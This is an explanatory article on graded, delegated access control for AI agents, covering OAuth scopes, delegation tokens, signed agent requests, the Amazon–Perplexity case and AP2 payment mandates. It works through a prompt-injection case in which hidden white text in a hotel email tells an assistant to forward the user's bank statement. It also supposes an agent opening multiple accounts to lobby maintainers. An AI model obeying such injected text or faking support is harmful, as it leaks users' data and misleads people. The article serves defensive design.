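# Graded trust instead of all-or-nothing access for AI agents that act for users

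## Why access systems built for people and fixed programs strain under AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Agents now read mail, spend money and change files for their users, so they need access to their users' accounts. The systems that grant this access were built when only people and fixed programs requested it. Typically, the user clicks "Allow" once, and the agent can then use the whole mailbox. Under the alternative, loosely called "graded trust", the agent receives a limited part of the user's authority, software outside the model checks what the agent tries to do, and the limits widen or narrow based on evidence.

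Graded trust for AI agents is part of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data and services. Most of its vocabulary is about fifty years old but still useful, and one small errand is enough to explain it.

### Ana's trip

Ana wants her AI agent to arrange a short work trip. She allows it to book one flight for up to €400 and one hotel for up to €600. It may check her calendar for the dates and use her mailbox to write to the airline and the hotel and read their replies. It may not do anything else, such as book a second room or a €410 flight, change somebody else's meeting, or search through her bank letters.

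Ana, her employer, the assistant and the airline's booking program are all principals, meaning people, organisations, programs or agents whose identity counts in an access decision. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principal the unit of accountability. When Ana types her password, the mail service authenticates her, which means it establishes who is making the request. When she then opens a message, the service makes an authorisation decision, which means it determines whether the request may go ahead. People often confuse the two. The difference matters a great deal with agents, because a service can establish beyond doubt who is making a request and still have no evidence of whether Ana wanted this particular email sent.

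The simplest way to decide who gets access is an access control list, which names the principals who may use a given object. Ana's colleague Ben can see her calendar because his name is on its list. Lists get tedious in a large organisation, so administrators define roles. Everyone with the "travel desk" role may book on the company account, and a new employee receives that role instead of forty separate entries. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, names two further mechanisms. Attribute-based control bases the decision on properties of the requester and the resource, such as a department or a sensitivity label. Capability-based control gives the requester an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use one particular resource.

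Outside applications should not need Ana's password because they hold tokens, digital credentials that show a service what a program may do. OAuth is the common standard for issuing tokens. As Google describes it to developers, the application asks for one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read the calendar". Ana logs in and sees what the application wants. If she agrees, Google's server issues an access token, which the application sends with each call.

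The rule of least privilege governs all of this. A principal should get only the authority its task needs, where authority means everything the principal is able and permitted to read, change or cause. For Ana's errand, the authority needed covers only two purchases, her free days and a few messages.

### A colleague, a payroll program and an assistant

If Ana gave the errand to a human colleague, the colleague might well get far more access than the errand needs, perhaps a shared login and a company card, and mostly nothing would go wrong. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives some reasons. People's accounts are fairly stable, and people roughly know the rules of good behaviour and what happens to those who break them. An employer can dismiss a colleague who reads Ana's bank letters.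 An agent can be dismissed too, in a sense, but the threat of dismissal does not obviously change what it does.

A nightly payroll program can read every salary in the company, which worries few people because its steps are fixed. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes deterministic behaviour as the condition on which scheduled jobs and similar automation were allowed into production systems. An engineer can read the program's code and list the tables it accesses. Such a program usually runs under a service account, which belongs to the application and involves no end-user consent.

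An AI agent uses discretion, as a person does, but often has the credentials of a fixed program. In *The Agent Access Model*, written for the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock (2026) observes that service accounts tend to have long-lived keys and broad permissions. If an agent that works for ten minutes gets such a key, the key outlives the work and stays in a log or in memory, where someone can reuse it. Agents also act faster than people, so alarms tuned to human activity may react only after an agent has read a table and sent it elsewhere. Cloudflare sells network controls and so has an interest in making this case, but the mismatch between how long the keys last and how long the agent works is clear regardless.

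### Two names on one request

The first strain concerns identity. When the assistant contacts a service for Ana, the service needs to know which agent is calling and for whom. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats these as separate problems: the agent software has to prove it is the client it claims to be, and the system has to authenticate the user and record what authority she meant to delegate.

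Many current systems record only one name. If the assistant works in a browser where Ana has already logged in, the hotel's website treats the assistant's actions as Ana's. An OAuth connection is better because it identifies the application, but it doesn't show which run of the agent made the call or for what task. South reports that services often log an agent's call in the same way as the user's own.

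Suppose Ana finds a non-refundable €590 hotel charge for the wrong week. The hotel's records show her account whether she or the assistant made the booking. Security engineers call this impersonation, where one party acts with another's credentials and the service cannot tell them apart. In delegation, the agent acts for Ana under its own identity, and the record holds both names.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that organisations keep one set of rules for people's accounts and another for machine accounts. An agent that follows a person's instructions and uses that person's permissions, but makes its own decisions along the way, fits neither set.

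### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

The assistant has no mailbox or money of its own, so it always acts on authority borrowed from someone else, possibly from several parties at once. Ana lends it her mailbox, and the company behind the assistant may lend it the company's account with a flight-search service. Borrowed authority caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

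Tymshare customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so engineers gave it a licence to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. When a customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

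The compiler had the right to access that file, but the customer did not. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters", the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and had no way to specify whose authority to use for each file. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than the party instructing it uses the extra authority on that party's behalf.

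Hardy shows why checking file names doesn't solve the problem. Banning output to other directories would break legitimate uses, and so would banning output to SYSX, since some customers might properly have access there. Banning output to the billing file alone would leave every other sensitive file exposed, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. By then, Tymshare's rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". The engineers next added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but they soon met applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy eventually came to favor capabilities. A capability is like a ticket that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. The customer hands over this ticket instead of a file name, and a customer who may not write to the billing file has no ticket for it.

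Ana's assistant asks a small hotel about a room. The reply gives the price and cancellation terms, but it also contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the guest's assistant to forward her latest bank statement to a certain address to confirm the booking. This is prompt injection: text that someone places in material an agent reads, with the aim of changing what the agent does. If the assistant follows the line, it finds the statement in Ana's mailbox and sends it. The mail service allows this because the assistant's token is genuine, unexpired and valid for both reading and sending. The attacker then has the statement without ever having had access to the mailbox.

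This closely resembles the Tymshare case, where the compiler's licence was separate from the file name. The permission to send is likewise separate from the recipient's address, which is text that the model fills in. Bucci and colleagues identify this separation between permission and the choice of what to use it on as the cause of the vulnerability. A ticket good only for replying to the hotel would have stopped the assistant from forwarding the statement, but not from copying Ana's bank balance into its reply to the hotel, so Hardy's cure is only partial.

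The Tymshare compiler was deterministic and did exactly what its input called for. A language model is harder to secure because it can follow instructions in text it was supposed to read only as information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and information because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside material as data and training models to prefer their proper instructions, but David C still calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. That forecast could be wrong, but a designer who relies on a complete fix puts Ana's mailbox at risk. It is safer to assume that a hotel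 email will eventually trick the assistant, and to limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

### Steps chosen after the permission

A third strain remains even without an attacker, because Ana gives permission before the assistant works out the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that programmers fix the pattern of calls in code in a conventional system. An agent assembles the pattern as it works, from what it has found so far.

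In the hotel search, the assistant could compare public web pages itself, upload Ana's dates and budget to an online comparison service, or hand the search to another agent. All three methods may lead to the same €540 room, but the last two give a third party her travel dates. Zhou and Zhang rightly conclude from such cases that permission for one method need not cover another, and that a finished task does not show that the agent stayed within its limits.

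Least privilege is therefore harder to apply. An engineer can list the payroll program's permissions once, but the assistant's needs change as it works. It needs the calendar only until it knows the dates, and a means of payment only after it has picked a room. Roles are a poor fit because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* argues, they assume stable access needs, while an agent discovers its needs during the task and may start subordinate agents with needs of their own. This makes it tempting to grant broad access at the start. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, an agent that pays bills just before they are due needs the power to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky venture.

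The instruction may also be unclear. South contrasts clicking a button on a form, which leaves a definite record of what the user wanted, with forwarding an email thread and adding a line of instruction. If Ana writes "same sort of hotel as last time", the assistant has to interpret how much she has authorised.

She should tell the agent to stay within limits, and this will often help. But the model receives her instruction through the same channel as the hotel's white text, and Silverlock objects that the white text can persuade the model to ignore the instruction. A limit holds only at an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software checks a request and can stop it.

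### What is binary about current practice

Current systems offer some choice between full access and none, although critics call them binary. Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail, and an application can ask to see only labels, or only message headers without the text. But Ana's assistant has to read replies and send messages in the background, and the scopes that allow this cover her mail as a whole. A few narrower scopes apply only while she has an add-on open. None of the fourteen is limited to one sender, recipient or task, so she cannot grant access only to mail from one hotel.

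The choice is binary in that Ana says yes or no once, to a whole application, for a long time. Google advises developers to request each scope only when they need it, but an application can use a scope repeatedly once it is granted. An access token expires fairly soon, but the application can then use a second credential, a refresh token, to get a new one without asking Ana again. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, notes that OAuth 2.0 sets no expiry for refresh tokens and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a Google refresh token stops working if, among other things, the user revokes it, it goes unused for six months or, where Gmail is involved, the user changes their password. An assistant that checks the mailbox every week never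 reaches the six-month limit, so the permission Ana gave for a trip that ended in March could still work in November.

This is starting to change. Watson writes that many services now issue shorter-lived refresh tokens, partly because mail and health data are too sensitive for indefinite access. The draft adds a standard field that gives an application the number of seconds left before the user's permission expires. In its example, the user grants access for ten days. Under those terms, Ana's assistant would lose access to the mailbox after ten days, even if she forgot about it.

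The complaint that access is "binary" is misplaced when applied to individual decisions, which have to end in yes or no. In the arrangement that South describes, one component intercepts the request and another answers "permit" or "deny". Grading can change how the system reaches that answer, but the email is still either sent or not. A system can hold the request until Ana replies, or save a draft instead of sending the email, but then saving the draft is the operation it permits.

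### Four things to grade

At least four separate quantities can vary, and Ana's trip gives each of them a concrete form.

| What varies | All-or-nothing version | Graded version for Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the grant | The whole mailbox and an open-ended card | Mail with the airline and the hotel; one flight up to €400, one hotel up to €600 |
| Duration and conditions | Until Ana remembers to revoke it | Until both bookings are complete, ten days at most, with tighter limits once the agent has read a stranger's email |
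| Evidence about the agent | One look at the application before connecting it | Results of tests, earlier bookings, mistakes that Ana had to correct |
| Response to a request | Run it or refuse it | Allow, allow and log, ask Ana, or deny |

Writers who call for graded trust often have only one of these rows in mind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for permissions that go "beyond binary access", by which it means limits on extent. For example, an agent might read certain database records but change nothing. Elsewhere, the paper proposes that access last only while an agent maintains its trust scores, which adds duration and evidence. HashiCorp's *Agentic AI changes the shape of trust* argues that trust cannot be a one-time decision, and mostly discusses duration and conditions. In its example, an agent finishes a report but leaves a cached credential behind, and three months later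 nobody can establish who did what. This is a vendor's scenario, not a documented incident, but Google's rules on refresh tokens make it plausible.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* is mainly about response. It proposes stricter authorisation for operations that change something as the risk rises, up to approval by several people. South proposes a milder version in which the component that permits or denies requests also assesses the risk of each one, letting routine requests through and asking the user about unusual ones. Google's Beyond Zero, as Silverlock describes it, uses a reasoning engine in each authorisation decision.

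The sources disagree about what "trust" means. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) bases trust on evidence about the agent, and moves the agent between graded levels of authority, often called trust tiers, as its condition changes. Silverlock uses the word for what a task can still do, and explicitly not for a judgement of the model's intent or reliability. Two companies using these different definitions could both advertise graded trust but share almost none of the same mechanisms.

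One kind of grading does not make up for the lack of another. If the assistant has made fifty faultless bookings, Ana can reasonably be asked fewer questions about hotels. That record does not justify opening her bank letters, which the task does not need, and if all fifty hotels were honest, it shows very little about how the assistant would handle the white text. An assistant with no record might still be acceptable under a €600 cap and a ten-day limit. But the cap would not prevent it from booking a €599 room in the wrong town. To catch that mistake, Ana needs to see the booking before the hotel charges her.

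Evidence is the hardest of the four to obtain because it has to be tied to a specific agent. If an assistant makes fifty bookings under Ana's name, they go on Ana's record and the assistant still has none. Giving the assistant its own identifier only partly solves this, because, as Bucci and colleagues warn, a malicious party can shut down an agent with a bad history and start another that behaves the same way.

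## Establishing which agent is asking and for whom

Ana's assistant can build or lose a record only if services recognise it from one booking to the next. But "the assistant" is a loose description, because at least five things are involved when it sends the hotel a request, and the hotel might want to identify any of them.

- The user, Ana. The hotel needs to know whose room it is and whom to charge, and the mail service needs to open the right mailbox.
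- The company that runs the assistant. A website deals with this company when it wants to complain, agree terms or cut off traffic that is overloading it.
- The software, meaning the particular application Ana connected. She grants scopes to an application and later revokes them from it.
- The model version. The company may swap the model overnight without changing anything Ana can see, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. A hotel hardly needs this to sell a room, but anyone deciding whether to raise the assistant's limits does.
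- The single run, which is one start of the assistant on one errand. Ana needs it if she wants to stop a run that has gone wrong and leave her other errands going.

Sending all five to every website would be a mistake, because each extra detail helps the website track Ana. To limit traffic, a website needs only the company's name. To handle a purchase, it needs to know who the user is and, in case of a dispute, which software and which run were involved.

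### What ends up in the log

For the non-refundable €590 room booked for the wrong week, the hotel's log might contain any of these entries, depending on who booked it and how.

| Log field | Ana books it herself | The assistant uses Ana's login | The assistant acts as her delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Acting party | none recorded | none recorded | Trip assistant, run 4471 |
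| Basis for access | Ana's login | Ana's login | Ana's grant of 2 March, one hotel up to €600 |
| Operation | Book room, €590 | Book room, €590 | Book room, €590 |

The first two entries are identical, so when the assistant impersonates Ana, the hotel cannot tell her actions from the assistant's. Impersonation also makes the assistant hard to stop, because Ana has to change her password, which locks out her own phone too. With delegation, the hotel can refuse run 4471 without affecting anything else.

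Impersonation persists because it is easy. The developer only has to pass the user's token along, as the software company Red Hat explains in a post on agent security. Its engineers built a demonstration of the alternative, in which the service receives the identities of both the user and the agent and applies both sets of limits. Bob may read finance and administration documents. The summarising agent he uses is set up for finance and engineering, so when it works for Bob it can read only finance documents. Bob can open three of the demonstration's five documents on his own and two through the agent. An agent impersonating Bob could have opened all three, because the service would have treated its requests as his. The service denies requests from an agent that isn't acting for a user.

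Naming both the agent and the user in a token helps only if services agree on which field holds which. In Red Hat's sample token, the main "subject" field holds the agent and a nested "actor" field holds the user. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the standard that the post follows, does the reverse, with the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. A service that reads only the subject field would therefore log the agent in the first case and Ana in the second. This could ruin the log as evidence, so services from different vendors should follow the standard's order.

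### Three tokens for one booking

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller design, which would let an outside service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. The design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets a provider such as Google confirm to other websites who has logged in.

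Ana first logs in with her provider. She then registers the assistant there, or the assistant's vendor does so for her in the background. Finally she issues a delegation to the assistant, which can now present three tokens to the hotel.

The user's ID token is the same one used for everyday logins. The provider's signature on it proves that the provider recognises this person as Ana, but the token contains no evidence that she wants a hotel room.

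The agent-ID token identifies the assistant. It may hold only a unique identifier, or it may also describe what the system can and cannot do. South and colleagues illustrate why a service might want this description with a doctor's agent that logs into a patient portal under the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and opens the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent handles only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. With a description of the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review. The token lets a service check where a claim about the assistant came from, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, because a careless vendor can sign a wrong description.

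The delegation token links the other two tokens. Ana signs it, and it refers to each of them, for example by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, so another agent cannot attach Ana's delegation to its own identity. The token should also include an expiry date or an address where the hotel can check whether Ana has revoked it, and it can list limits and summarise the goal. It proves that whoever controls Ana's signing key gave these permissions to this agent.

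That last condition is the hardest for ordinary users to meet, because few people look after a signing key. Ana's provider or an app on her phone would probably sign for her when she taps a button, so the proof would be only as reliable as that tap.

Privacy is also a concern, because if every hotel checks tokens with one provider, that provider can learn where Ana's assistant has been. South and colleagues discuss an alternative called verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a user or agent stores and presents directly. Some versions let the holder reveal only the facts a particular service needs. But developers would have to rebuild things that OpenID Connect already handles well, such as revocation, and South and colleagues expect mixtures of the two to be the most practical. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*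 reports that Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, has started to offer verifiable credentials that let an online shop check whose proxy an agent is and what it may buy.

The user's agent should also verify the agents it deals with. If the hotel uses an agent to answer guests, Ana's assistant needs proof that the agent belongs to the hotel before sending any payment details. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent settling a claim with an insurer's agent, where an impostor posing as the hospital's agent could submit fraudulent treatments.

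### Making a stolen token useless

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use, so a token left in a log file is worth stealing. The remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps to itself.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is an extension to OAuth that the IETF published in 2023. The assistant creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which lets anyone check its signatures. When it asks for an access token, it signs the request, and the server ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key. The assistant then sends a newly signed proof with the token on every call. The proof contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a one-off identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The mail service checks the signature and whether the key matches the token, and rejects a proof that is too old. It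 can also reject a proof whose identifier it has seen before.

A thief who copies the token from a log does not have the private key, so they cannot make a proof. Copying an old proof too helps very little, since it works only for the same address and for a short time.

DPoP leaves gaps that matter for agents. The proof does not cover the body of the request, so the assistant does not sign the recipient or text of an email. An attacker who tricks the model also does not need to steal the key, because the assistant will sign the request itself.

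A newly started agent still has to get a key that others have reason to trust. Companies usually handle this on their own servers with workload identity, where the infrastructure certifies a program's identity based on where and how it is running, so no password has to be left in a configuration file. SPIFFE is a standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE checks the running program against rules that an administrator wrote and gives it a short-lived certificate. Copies of a program that match the same rule normally get the same name, so an operator who wants to tell individual runs apart has to arrange that separately. Workload identity is much less useful for an assistant on Ana's laptop, where no administrator has written any rules.

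### Signed requests on the open web

The hotel's public website accepts visitors without having issued a token to anyone's assistant. Browsers and bots have long sent an identifying line of text called a user-agent string. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require AI agents to put an identifying snippet in their web requests. Anyone can type such a line or leave it out. An October 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to having people state their names at a door that nobody is watching.

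Web Bot Auth is a proposal to use a signature instead. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a known address on its website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the signature's creation and expiry times. It can also include the address of the public keys. The hotel's website, or a network company that filters its traffic, fetches the keys and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the hotel's domain name, nobody can reuse it at a different website.

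The hotel learns which company's agent is visiting but nothing about Ana. It can then limit one company's traffic, or admit some companies' agents and refuse others. The IETF set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. The specifications were still drafts at the end of that year, although Cloudflare was already checking such signatures and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was sending them. Adoption looks harder than the cryptography. According to the Infosecurity Magazine piece, agents still have no adopted protocol for proving who they are to another organisation, and this is why Amazon and Meta ended up fighting over terms of service.

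### Amazon against Muse and Comet

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can fill in forms, send emails and shop. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup saying an unauthorised AI agent was breaching Amazon's Conditions of Use.

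Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is a commercial grievance more than a security one. Amazon has shopping agents of its own, but according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, it says that its feature for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

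Meta did not respond when reporters asked about the block, but it had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. The agent can use passwords held in secure storage without seeing them. Digital Trends adds that, according to Meta, Muse asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves anything Muse sends online.

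Amazon objects that Meta's system stores passwords, and Meta replies that the model cannot read them. Both may be right. Hiding passwords from the model is useful because a malicious web page cannot trick the model into revealing a password it never had. The password manager 1Password does something similar for Anthropic's Claude. According to Biometric Update, the user approves a login with a fingerprint or face, 1Password fills in the password, and the access ends with the task. But unless the agent also identifies itself, the shop's log still shows an ordinary customer logging in. Amazon complains about this too, and Meta's published answer does not address it.

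Amazon's older dispute is with Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, and in November 2025 sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. The case centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an AI agent was active. Perplexity presumably didn't want to send one because Amazon could have used it to block the assistant. Any scheme that relies on agents identifying themselves faces the same problem, because companies will build agents that don't identify themselves if that keeps them from being blocked.

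Amazon had a useful precedent in a 2016 ruling for Facebook. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that ruling allows a website to revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that party. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction, finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

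The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The three judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who gains access. They also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal statute could make its own customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

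Perplexity has won on the injunction, but the ruling is narrow and the lawsuit continues. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the word "access" and the record in front of it, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a district judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

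A user cannot give an assistant permission on a website's behalf. Ana can decide what the assistant may do with her account, but not whether the hotel must serve software agents. A well-designed system therefore checks both Ana's grant and the website's rules, and accepts a refusal from the website. It should not let the model pose as a person to get around a block, even where the anti-hacking law might not apply. Courts and competition authorities, rather than the assistant, should decide whether big retailers ought to be free to shut out rival shopping agents.

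### NIST's open questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up agent identity in February 2026. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project in which NIST would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The paper is interesting mainly because its questions are so basic. They ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and who would enforce that. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how its keys should be issued, updated and revoked.

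Agents probably need both fixed and temporary identities. Ana needs a lasting identity for the software, without which it can't earn a record, and a temporary one for each run, so that its access can end with the errand. Keys are harder to manage because a company can issue one to every run automatically, but must also notice when the run has finished and withdraw any remaining access. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, among other standards, which automates creating and removing accounts across systems and could do part of this work.

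NIST also asks how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey what it intends, and how a system can link the agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. Its candidates include OAuth and OpenID Connect for access and login, and SPIFFE for workload identity. The first phase covers only agents inside organisations, where the same administrators can see both the agent and the systems it uses, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, but the project will not, at first, help a shop dealing with an agent like Muse.

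The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk by one of the paper's authors scheduled for 10 November. The announcement still describes the demonstration project as planned. Developers who need agent identities this year will have to build them from existing standards without a finished NIST guide.

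### What a verified identity leaves unproved

Suppose the hotel and the mail service adopt everything described so far. The assistant reads the hotel's email with the white text and forwards Ana's bank statement to the attacker. The mail service finds a valid user token, a valid agent token, a delegation with Ana's signature and a fresh proof from the right key, even though Ana did not want the email sent. Verifying identity establishes who is acting and on whose authority, but not whether the agent is following its user's wishes. Ana does gain a log entry that identifies the run that leaked the statement, which helps with the clean-up.

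Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of each later request. An identity check helps a service decide whether to allow contact, but the service still has to judge what the agent asks for.

Accounts are even weaker evidence, because an agent may be able to create its own. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a volunteer-run software project and then opens five accounts to argue for it. A maintainer could mistake that one agent for five supporters unless each account is tied to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified person or company.

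When identity breaks down inside an organisation, the signs are usually mundane:

- Several agents share one account or key, or an agent shares one with a person.
- The log has Ana's name on a purchase made while she was asleep, and nobody can tell whether she had scheduled it, an agent decided on it, or a thief did it.
- The only way to stop an agent is to change its user's password.
- An agent keeps working after the employee who started it has left.
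- Staff recognise agents by guessing from patterns in their traffic. Infosecurity Magazine says that Amazon had to do this with Muse, and calls it expensive and brittle.

An administrator can look for most of these in an afternoon. They can pick ten actions at random from last week's log and ask a colleague to name the user, the software and the run behind each one. They can then revoke a single run and see what else stops working.

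## Writing a grant that fits the task

A grant is the part of a user's authority that she gives to an agent for a task, together with its conditions. Software can check requests against a grant only if someone has written it out in full. When the assistant acted as Ana's delegate, the hotel's log recorded the basis for access as "Ana's grant of 2 March, one hotel up to €600", which leaves out most of the grant.

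### Ana's grant, field by field

| Field | Ana's grant | What ordinary OAuth scopes allow |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | See free times, read and send mail, book | See free times, read mail, send mail |
| Resources | Her calendar; messages to and from the airline and the hotel | Her calendar; every message in the mailbox |
| Recipients | The airline and the hotel | Anyone |
| Amounts | €400 for the flight, €600 for the hotel | No such field |
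| Number of uses | One flight, one hotel | Any number |
| Expiry | When both bookings are complete, or on 12 March | Usually when Ana remembers to revoke access |

Scopes work well for calendars. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 17 Google Calendar scopes, one of which covers only free and busy times, so the assistant can find a free day without reading what Ana is doing on the others. Scopes work badly for mail and purchases. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a scope describes an operation without its details. A bank's scope can permit "transfer" but can't narrow that to "transfer $100 to Bob", and the bank can't tell one permitted transfer from another.

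*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the agent passes, how much data comes back, and what a subordinate agent receives. Developers have mostly worked on the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they let developers restrict the list of tools but by default did not check whether each call was authorised. Hiding the "delete mail" tool from Ana's assistant is worthwhile, but it doesn't limit whom the assistant can write to.

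Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, is meant to fill the gap. The application sends a structured description of the action it is requesting, which can include concrete values such as an amount and a payee. *Beyond OAuth* objects that each call would still need its own authorisation, so the user ends up confirming every step. The objection holds if each description contains exact values, because nobody can write "€540 to this hotel" before the assistant has found the hotel. But a booking service could also accept a description with a maximum, such as "one room, up to €600", and Ana could approve that before the search begins. The bigger obstacle is that every service has to decide which descriptions it accepts and then enforce them. If the mail service has no field for recipients, Ana's grant can't limit whom the assistant emails.

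*Beyond OAuth* proposes deriving the permitted operations from the user's request, signing them, and using ordinary code to check each call against them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that this derivation can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have gone further than mail services in writing down limits. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, including the credential provider, which supplies the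 payment details. Each mandate can be "open", meaning it sets limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or "closed", meaning it authorises one finished purchase.

If Ana wants the assistant to book the hotel while she is busy, version 0.2 of the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, works like this:

1. The assistant drafts open mandates containing her limits.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows Ana the limits. She approves them, and the surface signs the mandates. They include the assistant's public key, so another agent can't use them.
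3. The assistant finds a €540 room, and the hotel signs a checkout with the details.
4. The assistant signs closed mandates for that checkout and sends them along with the open ones.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against Ana's limits before it releases a payment credential, and the hotel checks the checkout. Both have to do this in deterministic code.

The limits can cover details such as the amount, payee, card, merchant and items. Ana's €600 hotel limit would be entered as 60000 because AP2 defines the maximum amount in cents. However, one example in the documentation gives the maximum as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who followed that example could read Ana's limit as €60,000.

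The €590 room for the wrong week would pass the price check. The protocol's date limit applies to when the payment happens, not which nights Ana stays. The list of permitted items could catch the mistake only if the hotel gave every combination of room and night its own identifier and the assistant listed the acceptable ones in advance. AP2 allows extensions, so a travel company could define a limit on which nights can be booked. A hotel that can't tell whether a booking fits can also ask Ana to approve the final purchase herself.

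AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. It also forbids the shopping agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected, so that the agent can't approve several purchases with the same mandate. This rule relies on the agent to comply, which is strange because the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful credential provider would therefore count the purchases itself.

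### Computing the ceiling

Ana can't give an agent authority she doesn't have, and other parties have rules too. In the Agent Access Model, Silverlock combines these limits when a task starts. The system takes an approved template for the task and keeps only the permissions that both the person who started the task and the agent service have. It then applies the resource owners' rules. The result is a capability ceiling, the most that the agent can do during the task.

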